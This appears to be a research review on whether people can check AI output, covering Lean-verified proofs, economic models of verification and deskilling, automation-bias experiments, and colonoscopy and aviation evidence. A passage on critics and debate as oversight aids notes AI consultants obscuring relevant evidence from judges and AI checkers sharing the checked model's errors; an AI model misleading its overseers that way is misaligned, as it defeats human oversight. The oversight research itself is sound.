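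None of these checks required anyone to understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide to it, a 265-page draft written with AI, still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. People confirmed the result in a day, after mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 160 years. This is strong evidence that checking work does not always require the skill to do it.

But Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard shows a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, though nobody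 could prove it. A misstatement that happened to be true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because its proof would pass every step-by-step check.

A formal proof can also prove the wrong theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of the 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean's check could easily have assumed so.

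The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case for checking. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) shows that people had written the formal statement before the proof existed. Experts had vetted the statement, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math formalised in October, is harder to vet because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

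Vetting a statement takes only part of a mathematician's skill, because a person has to know the definitions and read Lean but doesn't have to be able to find the proof. That part may still depend on practice with proofs, since the people who now vet statements learned what the definitions mean partly by proving things with them. Nobody has shown how well someone could vet statements after leaving all the proofs to AI.

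### Expertise as a by-product of routine work

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so people have to do the checking. In Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, their time becomes the scarce input. AI's output counts as useful only if AI can produce it more cheaply than a person and someone can check it for less than the employer is willing to pay. The cost of checking is:

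Cost = w × t / S

S is the checker's expertise, w is the checker's wage, and t is how long a mistake takes to reveal itself. Experts can foresee a bad result sooner, which lowers the cost of checking, but they also earn more. An expert with four times a beginner's S is the cheaper checker only if they earn less than four times as much. Checking costs most where mistakes take years to appear, as in business strategy.

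Catalini and colleagues treat expertise as a stock that people build mainly through routine work. In slightly simplified notation, it changes over time as follows:

dS/dt = a × E^γ × (R + σP)^(1 − γ) − bS

E is time in formal education, R is time on routine work, and P is time on practice for its own sake, such as simulations. σ, from 0 to 1, is how much an hour of such practice teaches compared with an hour of real work. γ, also from 0 to 1, is the importance of theory, a is the speed of learning, and b is the rate at which expertise decays. Because education and practice are multiplied together, someone with no practice at all eventually has no expertise, however much formal education they get.

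Suppose γ is 0.3 and people spend 20 per cent of their time on education and 40 per cent on routine work. AI then cuts routine work to 10 per cent. The table shows how the long-run result depends on what people do with the time they save.

| Use of the saved time | Long-run expertise (before AI = 100) |
|---|---|
| Checking AI's output | 38 |
| Formal education | 50 |
| Practice that teaches half as much as real work | 72 |
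| Practice that teaches as much as real work | 100 |

The first row is so low because the equation includes no learning from time spent finding AI's mistakes. If the added hours of checking taught half as much as routine work, expertise would fall to 72 instead of 38. Wei and Zhou's model of childhood is built on nearly the opposite assumption, that checking builds judgement directly. Neither model comes with evidence on how much checking teaches, although this largely determines whether a profession that stops doing its routine work can keep supervising that work.

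Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI as evidence that beginners are losing jobs in which they could train. That figure doesn't measure expertise, and researchers disagree about whether AI caused such declines. The model also treats unchecked output as worse than useless, which is too pessimistic if AI is usually right.

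An employer could have a second AI do the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it may share the first one's errors. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 10 per cent of tasks. If the checker misses one in ten mistakes of every kind, mistakes remain in 1 per cent of tasks. If it learned from the same data as the first AI and misses six in ten, they remain in 6 per cent, although the employer has checked just as much work. Catalini and colleagues assume that AI systems share errors but do not estimate how often. The programs that checked the Riemann proof are less likely to share errors, because they apply fixed logical rules and different people wrote them.

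### Checking as a separate ability

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, treat checking and doing as separate abilities. In their model, a worker has one score for how reliably they catch AI's errors and another for how efficiently they do the task themselves. The worker decides whether to delegate a task and how much effort to put into checking the result. A worker who finds an error does the task again by hand. The chance that a delegated task ends up right is:

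pₐ + (1 − pₐ) × φ × p_w

pₐ is the chance that AI gets it right, φ is the chance that the worker catches an error, and p_w is the chance that the worker then does the task correctly. With the settings in the main example of Huang and colleagues, AI is right 65 per cent of the time and a worker 75 per cent. A worker who caught every error would get 91 per cent of tasks right. If that worker could not do the task at all, the figure would stay at 65 per cent, however good they were at checking. They could still reject bad work or pass it to someone else, but they could not correct it.

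The next table applies the same settings and formulas to invented scores for four workers. "Fast" and "slow" describe how efficiently each worker does the task by hand.

| Worker | Right without AI | Choice with AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, poor at checking | 75% | Delegates without checking | 65% |
| Slow, poor at checking | 75% | Delegates without checking | 65% |
| Fast, good at checking | 75% | Delegates and checks | 81% |
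| Slow, good at checking | 75% | Delegates and checks | 80% |

With AI, the ability to check matters far more than speed. Poor checkers delegate to save effort and don't check because they would catch too few errors to make it worthwhile, not because they are lazy or overconfident. The extra mistakes mostly hurt the employer.

A small improvement in checking can make results slightly worse. At one level of efficiency in this example, a worker just below a threshold of checking ability does everything by hand and gets 75 per cent right, while one just above it delegates to AI, catches about a third of its errors and gets 74 per cent right.

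Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the two abilities from real data, using a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts' findings in 45 per cent of cases and AI matched them in 37 per cent. With AI's help, the clinician matched them in 39 per cent and took a third less time. From this they infer that the clinician caught about 9 per cent of AI's errors. That estimate depends on a single case, since AI alone matched the experts in 14 cases and the clinician with AI's help did so in 15. They offer it as an illustration, not a test of the model.

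The model does not explain how people learn to check work. Huang and colleagues find that improving their checking often lets workers reach an employer's standard with the least investment, but this assumes that checking and doing can be trained separately. If students learn to catch errors mainly by making and correcting their own, delegating their exercises to AI would weaken both abilities.

### What different checks require

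How much skill a checker needs varies by task. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the arguments above, not a measurement.

| Oversight task | Knowledge it takes | Does the checker need the skill of doing the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming two factors of a large number | Multiplication | No |
| Confirming the steps of a formal proof | How to run independent checking programs | No |
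| Judging whether a formal statement says what people meant | The definitions and the formal language | Partly: the concepts, but not how to find the proof |
| Correcting grammar | The rules of grammar | Yes, almost entirely |
| Checking the facts in a long report | Reliable sources, and which claims matter most | Partly |
| Noticing that something is missing | What a good answer would contain | Mostly |
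| Judging whether the goal was right | What the people affected need | Often not, but the checker must know the setting |
| Judging a plan whose results take years to appear | How similar plans turned out | Probably, along with long experience |
| Correcting an error or taking over | How to do the task, and the current situation | Yes, with recent practice |

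## Experiments on people checking AI output

If people learn to catch errors in a task by doing it themselves, those who learn it with AI's help should be worse at catching them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers. In other experiments, researchers give people wrong advice from an AI and record who notices.

### Learning a library with AI

The programmers all had at least a year's experience with the Python language, and most worked as professionals or freelancers. They had to learn Trio, a library (ready-made code) for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could ask an AI assistant, which could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code, and debugging (finding and explaining errors).

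Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that programmers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The effect was 0.74 SD, and chance would produce one that large about once in a hundred experiments. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points, not 17.) Programmers with AI took about 23 minutes and those without it took about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished.

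The gap was largest on debugging and smallest on reading code, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. They suspect that people learned to debug by getting stuck. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, including some that are hard to fix without understanding how Trio works, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

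| How people used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
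| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who delegated the checking to AI scored lowest and were the slowest. But people chose how to use AI, and those who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask it to fix everything. The groups were also tiny. The score of 86 per cent comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence that having AI write the code first is the best way to learn.

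### From debugging to oversight

Debugging is part of the skill of overseeing AI. If AI writes a Trio program and leaves out a necessary command, a reviewer who does not know the command is needed will probably miss the mistake. The programmers who had learned with AI were less prepared to catch such errors.

But nobody in the experiment checked AI's work. People answering a debugging question know there is something to find, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether to look at all. Reviewers can also run tests and read the documentation, and they have to judge whether the program does what its users need, which no quiz on a library covers. The programmers took the quiz right after working for an hour at most, so it does not show whether those with AI would have caught up once their jobs required them to know Trio. The experiment supports the claim that delegation weakens knowledge that reviewers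 use, but it did not measure how many more errors they would miss as a result.

### Wrong advice for novices and experts

Researchers test how well people check AI output by giving them AI advice that is sometimes wrong. They are looking for automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

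In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Half of the estimates were wrong. The trainees had to choose the next step, such as ordering a biopsy.

| Experiment | Experience | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
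|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 2023 | Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Mammograms, 2023 | Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Mammograms, 2023 | Very experienced | 82% | 46% |
| Written reports, 2026 | Early-stage trainees | 77% | 45% |
| Written reports, 2026 | Advanced trainees | 91% | 89% |

In the mammogram experiment, the three groups did almost equally well when the AI was right. A hospital that judged its radiologists on such cases would see no reason to value experience, and would discover the difference only when the AI was wrong.

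Experience protected the advanced trainees almost completely from the AI's errors, but the most experienced radiologists in the 2023 study got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI was wrong. The errors may have been easier for trainees to catch because the reports described the findings in words. Trainees only had to know what the findings meant, whereas the radiologists had to see them in an image. The AI's wrong estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points, and they came up half the time, so trainees had good reason to distrust it.

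In the newer experiment, nobody worked without AI, so part of the early-stage trainees' drop from 77 to 45 per cent may have come from losing good advice rather than from being influenced by bad advice. The advanced trainees had all completed a placement in breast imaging, but they also had more general training, and either could have helped them.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports a study in which the AI made its own mistakes. Clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their own. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, junior trainees rejected its advice 20 per cent of the time, senior trainees 16 per cent and professors 34 per cent. Senior trainees were better than juniors at choosing which advice to reject. They ended up with the right diagnosis in 14 of the 30 cases where they rejected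 it, compared with 8 of 48 for juniors and 11 of 26 for professors.

Even the professors were wrong more often than right when they overruled this AI. In total, seeing its advice led clinicians to correct 384 wrong diagnoses and to change 46 right ones to wrong ones. When AI is this much better than its users, most of their objections will be mistaken, though the share will be smaller for experts.

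Less experienced people can also improve on an AI's answers. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students who used an AI made more accurate diagnoses than either the AI alone or students without it. To be more accurate than the AI, they must have corrected more mistakes than they introduced.

### Errors that experience did not catch

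Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found no sign that experience helped programmers judge assertions written by AI. An assertion is a line of code that tests whether a program's result meets a condition, so a reviewer can read it instead of the whole program. The 86 Python programmers in the study accepted 74 per cent of the correct assertions but rejected only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones.

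The 49 per cent is better than guesswork, because the programmers rejected only 26 per cent of the correct assertions. They could partly tell the two apart, but leaned towards accepting. In the most extreme case, the program had to list the items that two lists share, without repeats. The incorrect assertion did not remove repeats, so it could fail on a correct answer. Only 10 per cent of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

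None of years of experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions predicted who judged well. But everyone could read Python and most had between one and ten years' experience, so this does not show that knowledge is useless. The programs were also short puzzles, and experience may help more in a big system, where finding an error depends on knowing how the parts fit together.

The programmers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Plain-English explanations did not make them more accurate overall. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions raised their confidence from 3.99 to 4.25, and they were less accurate with these than with complete explanations.

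*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German institute over six months. People who used ChatGPT on hard mathematics problems reportedly remained confident in its solutions but were less sure that they could prove them correct. By the third survey, only 48 per cent of answers to the hardest problem were right.

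These surveys are weak evidence that using AI reduces people's ability to check its output. They had 21, 36 and 23 participants, all volunteers from one campus, and some joined or left between surveys, so changes over time may only reflect differences in who took part. The researchers had no comparison group without AI and ran no statistical tests. Each difficulty level had only one problem. Only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem rated their confidence, so the confidence figures for the hardest problem may come from about a dozen people.

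### Why people miss errors

A person may miss an error because they lack the knowledge to spot it, are not paying attention or have too little time, or because finding it is not worth the effort. These causes need different remedies, and more practice at the task directly addresses only the lack of knowledge.

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied people learning statistics with a chatbot designed to sometimes give wrong information. According to a press release from Li's university, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens, 2025), the 177 learners had a textbook, a search engine and a button for reporting errors, and were offered a small bonus for using the button. They still had only about a 15 per cent chance of reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25 to 30 per cent of the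 affected practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for learners whose chatbot made none. The errors did more harm to learners who knew less statistics beforehand.

Some learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This can work for an expert, who will usually know something that a wrong answer contradicts. A beginner knows little that it could contradict, and so sees no reason to open the textbook. Beginners may therefore fail to check because they know too little, and being warned to be careful doesn't help them know where to look.

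Physicians know much more, and a warning seems to help them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. Each worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and the researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, along with a traffic light for each case that showed how strongly three other models' ratings supported the recommendation. This group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

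The physicians in the other group presumably knew as much medicine, so a difference in medical knowledge cannot explain the gap. Their training in AI had not solved the problem either. But the traffic light not only made people alert, it also showed them which recommendations to doubt. It would also miss any error that the rating models shared with ChatGPT.

A general warning is a purer test of attention. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of people who were warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 82 per cent of those who were not. These figures are self-reported, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI had erred.

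The evidence on time is less direct. Programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment spent an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they missed it. Longer study may have revealed the errors, or people who already suspected an error may have taken longer to confirm it. Accurate explanations added about 20 seconds per assertion without improving judgement, so extra time did not help by itself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. They may lack the time to check it, or they may sensibly decide not to.

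Incentives are the least studied of the four causes. Li and colleagues offered every learner the bonus, so their results show that a small payment was not enough, but they don't show whether it helped. At work, incentives may discourage careful checking. The registry entry for an earlier trial with physicians, which MedPath reproduces, lists pay that rewards speed over thoroughness as a possible cause of automation bias, alongside fatigue and time pressure. The incentive to check also depends on knowledge. In the model of Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, poor checkers skip checking because they would find too few errors to justify the effort.

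Researchers could test whether reviewers miss errors because they lack knowledge or for other reasons by telling some of them that a document contains exactly one error, giving them plenty of time and paying them well to find it. Reviewers who still missed the error would lack the knowledge to find it. If most of this group found the error while ordinary reviewers did not, better working conditions would improve oversight more than more years of training.

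### AI help for weaker checkers

Less skilled people might check well if another AI helped them. One method uses a critic, a model that points out possible flaws in an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics also reported flaws that did not exist, so people still had to decide which criticisms to believe.

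AI can also suggest how to check an answer. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), non-experts received up to six AI-written guidelines for investigating an AI's answer. When the answer was wrong, experts thought at least one guideline would probably steer a non-expert towards the truth, but often fewer than half of the guidelines would.

A more ambitious method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI judges which answer is right. The hope is that the judge will recognise a flaw they could not find alone once the opposing AI points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

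Early results were mixed. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about a text they could not read in full. A year later, debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the human judges' mistakes in those consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But in later experiments with AI judges, when the debaters had no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

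*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test, which involved 507 people in five experiments. Non-expert judges chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as mirror life, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

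| Help from AI | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 46% | 65% |

Debate therefore helped where a single adviser did not, and judges who felt very confident after a debate were more often right. But judges chose between only two statements, so guessing would be right half the time. After a debate, judges working alone still chose the false statement in 42 per cent of cases. When they then answered a different question on the same topic, the improvement was smaller, from 51 to 58 per cent, and could easily be due to chance. The debate may have helped them answer one question without teaching them much about the topic.

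In discussions among similar judges, those who were right but outnumbered switched to the majority view more often than those who were wrong and outnumbered. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups.

Two AI judges did far better than the human judges on the same set of topics, partly because the researchers had arranged for half of the people to start from a false belief. GPT-5.2 was right 85 per cent of the time before it read any debate and 90 per cent afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance. An employer might prefer an AI judge, but a high score does not make it a safe replacement for people, because it may share the debaters' mistakes.

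Debate does not yet make non-experts reliable checkers. Carro and colleagues did not include expert judges, so their results do not show how much debate narrows the gap between experts and non-experts.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers need to know the right answers to score checkers, so they choose mistakes that experts agree on and that a person can find within minutes. They rarely test whether people notice a missing warning, a badly chosen goal or a plan that will fail in five years, though long experience may matter most for catching these errors.

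The AI output in these experiments also contains far more errors than good AI systems make. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of the errors researchers had inserted and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. If experts this accurate reviewed 1,000 outputs, half of them wrong, they would catch 220 errors and raise 50 false alarms, so about four in five of their objections would be justified. If only 50 of the outputs were wrong, they would catch 22 errors and raise 95 false alarms, so about four in five of their objections would be mistaken. Reviewers who kept finding that their doubts were groundless might well stop looking for errors. The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge described would make this worse, but a short experiment in which many of the outputs are wrong cannot show this effect.

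Studies that use AI's own mistakes avoid an artificial error rate, but they have to establish what people would have decided without the AI, because cases that AI gets wrong may also be hard for people. The ear-disease study did this by recording each clinician's diagnosis before showing the AI's. Otherwise, a clinician who had independently made the same mistake would have appeared to have been misled by the AI.

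The known answers also come from people. In the trainee experiment, two radiologists agreed on the correct decision for each case. Carro and colleagues wrote both the true and the false statements. If an AI knew more than any expert, neither the person overseeing it nor a researcher measuring that person's performance would have known answers to check against.

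## Evidence from professions that already work with automation

Most experiments on checking AI's output last about an hour, too short for a skill to fade. Doctors and airline pilots have worked with automated systems for months or years, and researchers have tested some of them with the system switched off. These professionals learned their skills before they relied on automation, so any loss is deskilling. Evidence on never-skilling, which has to come from trainees, is scarcer.

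### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of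 the 648 patients they examined without AI. This is a drop of 6 points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lost skill after using AI.

However, the doctors may have had different patients in the later period. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower than before. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences probably remain. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. These patients may have had fewer adenomas.

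The results with AI fit this explanation. AI raises detection in most randomised trials, yet doctors who used it in the later months found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no more than they had found earlier without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may exaggerate AI's benefit, because doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it.

Doctors were also busier in the second period, and a doctor who hurries will miss adenomas without having lost any skill. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that doctors may have been tired or short of time. Zhou notes that the study did not report withdrawal time, how long a doctor inspects the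 bowel while pulling the camera out.

With only 19 doctors, a few can also change the result considerably. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen only to 26.4 per cent, so about two-thirds of the drop came from these five women. Their high starting rate may have been partly luck, in which case it would have fallen anyway.

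Critics also point out that two secondary outcomes did not fall significantly. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find this hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. This objection is the weakest. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, but it varies more from patient to patient, so chance is harder to rule out. Advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the study could easily have missed a fall of a fifth.

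### Colonoscopy in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tracked 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The less experienced doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial.

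| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, their odds of finding a growth were almost the same as at the start, after allowing for differences between doctors. Their unadjusted rate was higher than before AI mainly because three doctors with lower rates did few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from about 23 per cent, which would be a fall, to about 31 per cent, which would be a rise. This range only just excludes a fall as large as the Polish one.

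Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors were not. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have developed a habit of searching less carefully but kept the ability to search well. Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths.

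The difference may have other causes. The experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues also left out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, so their measure would not show a decline in finding the smallest ones.

Doctors might also search less because they are focusing on something more useful. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that AI may free doctors to expose more of the bowel and to judge which growths matter. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called for better trials and described their own study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

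A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 examinations of similar patients and found that detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. But the doctors also gained three years of ordinary experience, which could have hidden a modest loss of skill.

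*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, in the examinations without AI. It suggests that AI's marks may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. This would be a failure of oversight, because it would happen while doctors were using AI. However, Okumura and colleagues did not assign patients at random, so more people with cancer may have been examined without AI.

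### Which flying skills fade

Researchers have studied the loss of manual skill longest in aviation. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues tested pilots who had not flown for four months. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

Computers do much of the flying on automated aircraft. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off.

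The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. While arriving at the airport, they strayed from the assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases without either system and in 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They went off course only once.

The pilots did worse at navigating without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them. Nearly all could operate the older radio equipment, but seven were at least two nautical miles off the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot finished the exercise without a significant error.

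Casner and colleagues then switched off the system that warns of faults, without telling the pilots, and made some instruments give false readings.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many were slow to work out what it was or how to respond. Twelve of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed reading was false, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of all the pilots set it off at least four times.

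This experiment does not prove that automation caused the errors, because Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who flew without automation. Some of the tasks may always have been hard. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better on the faults, which does not fit well with the view that the pilots only lacked recent practice.

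Attention may explain part of the difference between pilots. Their minds wandered about 20 per cent of the time on autopilot and 7 per cent when they flew by hand without the flight director. Those who reported more wandering made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow the flight while the computer flies it. But pilots who struggle with navigation may be more inclined to let their minds wander.

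In *Diminishing Skills?*, however, Gillen (2010) found that 30 airline pilots performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence when they flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The two studies used different tasks and standards, so pilots may fly well enough by hand to avoid large errors while still falling below the licence standard.

### Why thinking skills are closer to oversight

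Pilots need hand-flying skills once they decide to take over from the computer. To make that decision, they have to know where the aircraft should be and notice that it is somewhere else. Casner told Inside Science that pilots without automation have to build a mental picture of this and keep updating it, which is "flat-out intellectual work". Pilots watching the computer need the same picture to catch its mistakes.

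Someone can therefore keep the more visible part of a skill and still be a poor supervisor. A programmer who writes correct lines of code may not notice that an AI's program solves the wrong problem. Pupils with pocket calculators still had to work out what problem to solve, but AI can take over that thinking too, just as the flight management computer took over navigation.

Aviation regulators ask pilots to maintain both manual flying and monitoring skills. Under *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the American regulator, the FAA, each pilot should know the aircraft's current and intended path and be "fully capable" of flying it by hand. Airlines should identify suitable opportunities for pilots to practise this on ordinary flights. The guidance also treats monitoring as part of managing the flight, not as a separate topic. A bulletin from the European regulator, EASA, seeks a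 balance between automation and manual skill. Neither document is binding.

Whether pilots get enough practice is less clear. According to AviTrader's *Report reveals FAA currently failing to ensure manual flying skills*, an earlier government audit found that the FAA could not determine how often pilots flew manually. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* cites restrictive airline policies and pilots' fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes as barriers to practice. This fear gives pilots a reason to leave the autopilot on, even if practice would make later flights safer.

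### Trainees who get less practice

Robotic surgery shows how a new technology can take practice away from beginners. A surgeon needs a trainee's help in open surgery, but can do most of a robotic operation alone, controlling the instruments from a console. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), a two-year study of American teaching hospitals, the management researcher Matthew Beane found that most trainees in robotic surgery did not become competent through the approved training. A minority became competent by specialising early, rehearsing outside the operating theatre and operating with little supervision.

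These trainees lost practice because the surgeon, who still controls the robot, no longer needed their help, not because they delegated their work to a machine. Novices in Ide's model of mentoring lose practice in much the same way. Students who delegate exercises to AI also lose practice, but they can choose to do the work themselves, which Beane's trainees often could not.

Medical trainees now use AI widely, but few studies have followed what they learn. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 85.5 per cent of trainees already used AI for clinical decisions, writing or research, but 97.1 per cent had received no formal teaching about it. It also describes an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate than students who had no explanations. The misled students' confidence also no longer matched whether they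 were right. Tsim and colleagues use "mis-skilling" to mean learning something wrong while appearing to learn properly. A single experiment cannot show whether the students would still make the same mistakes as doctors.

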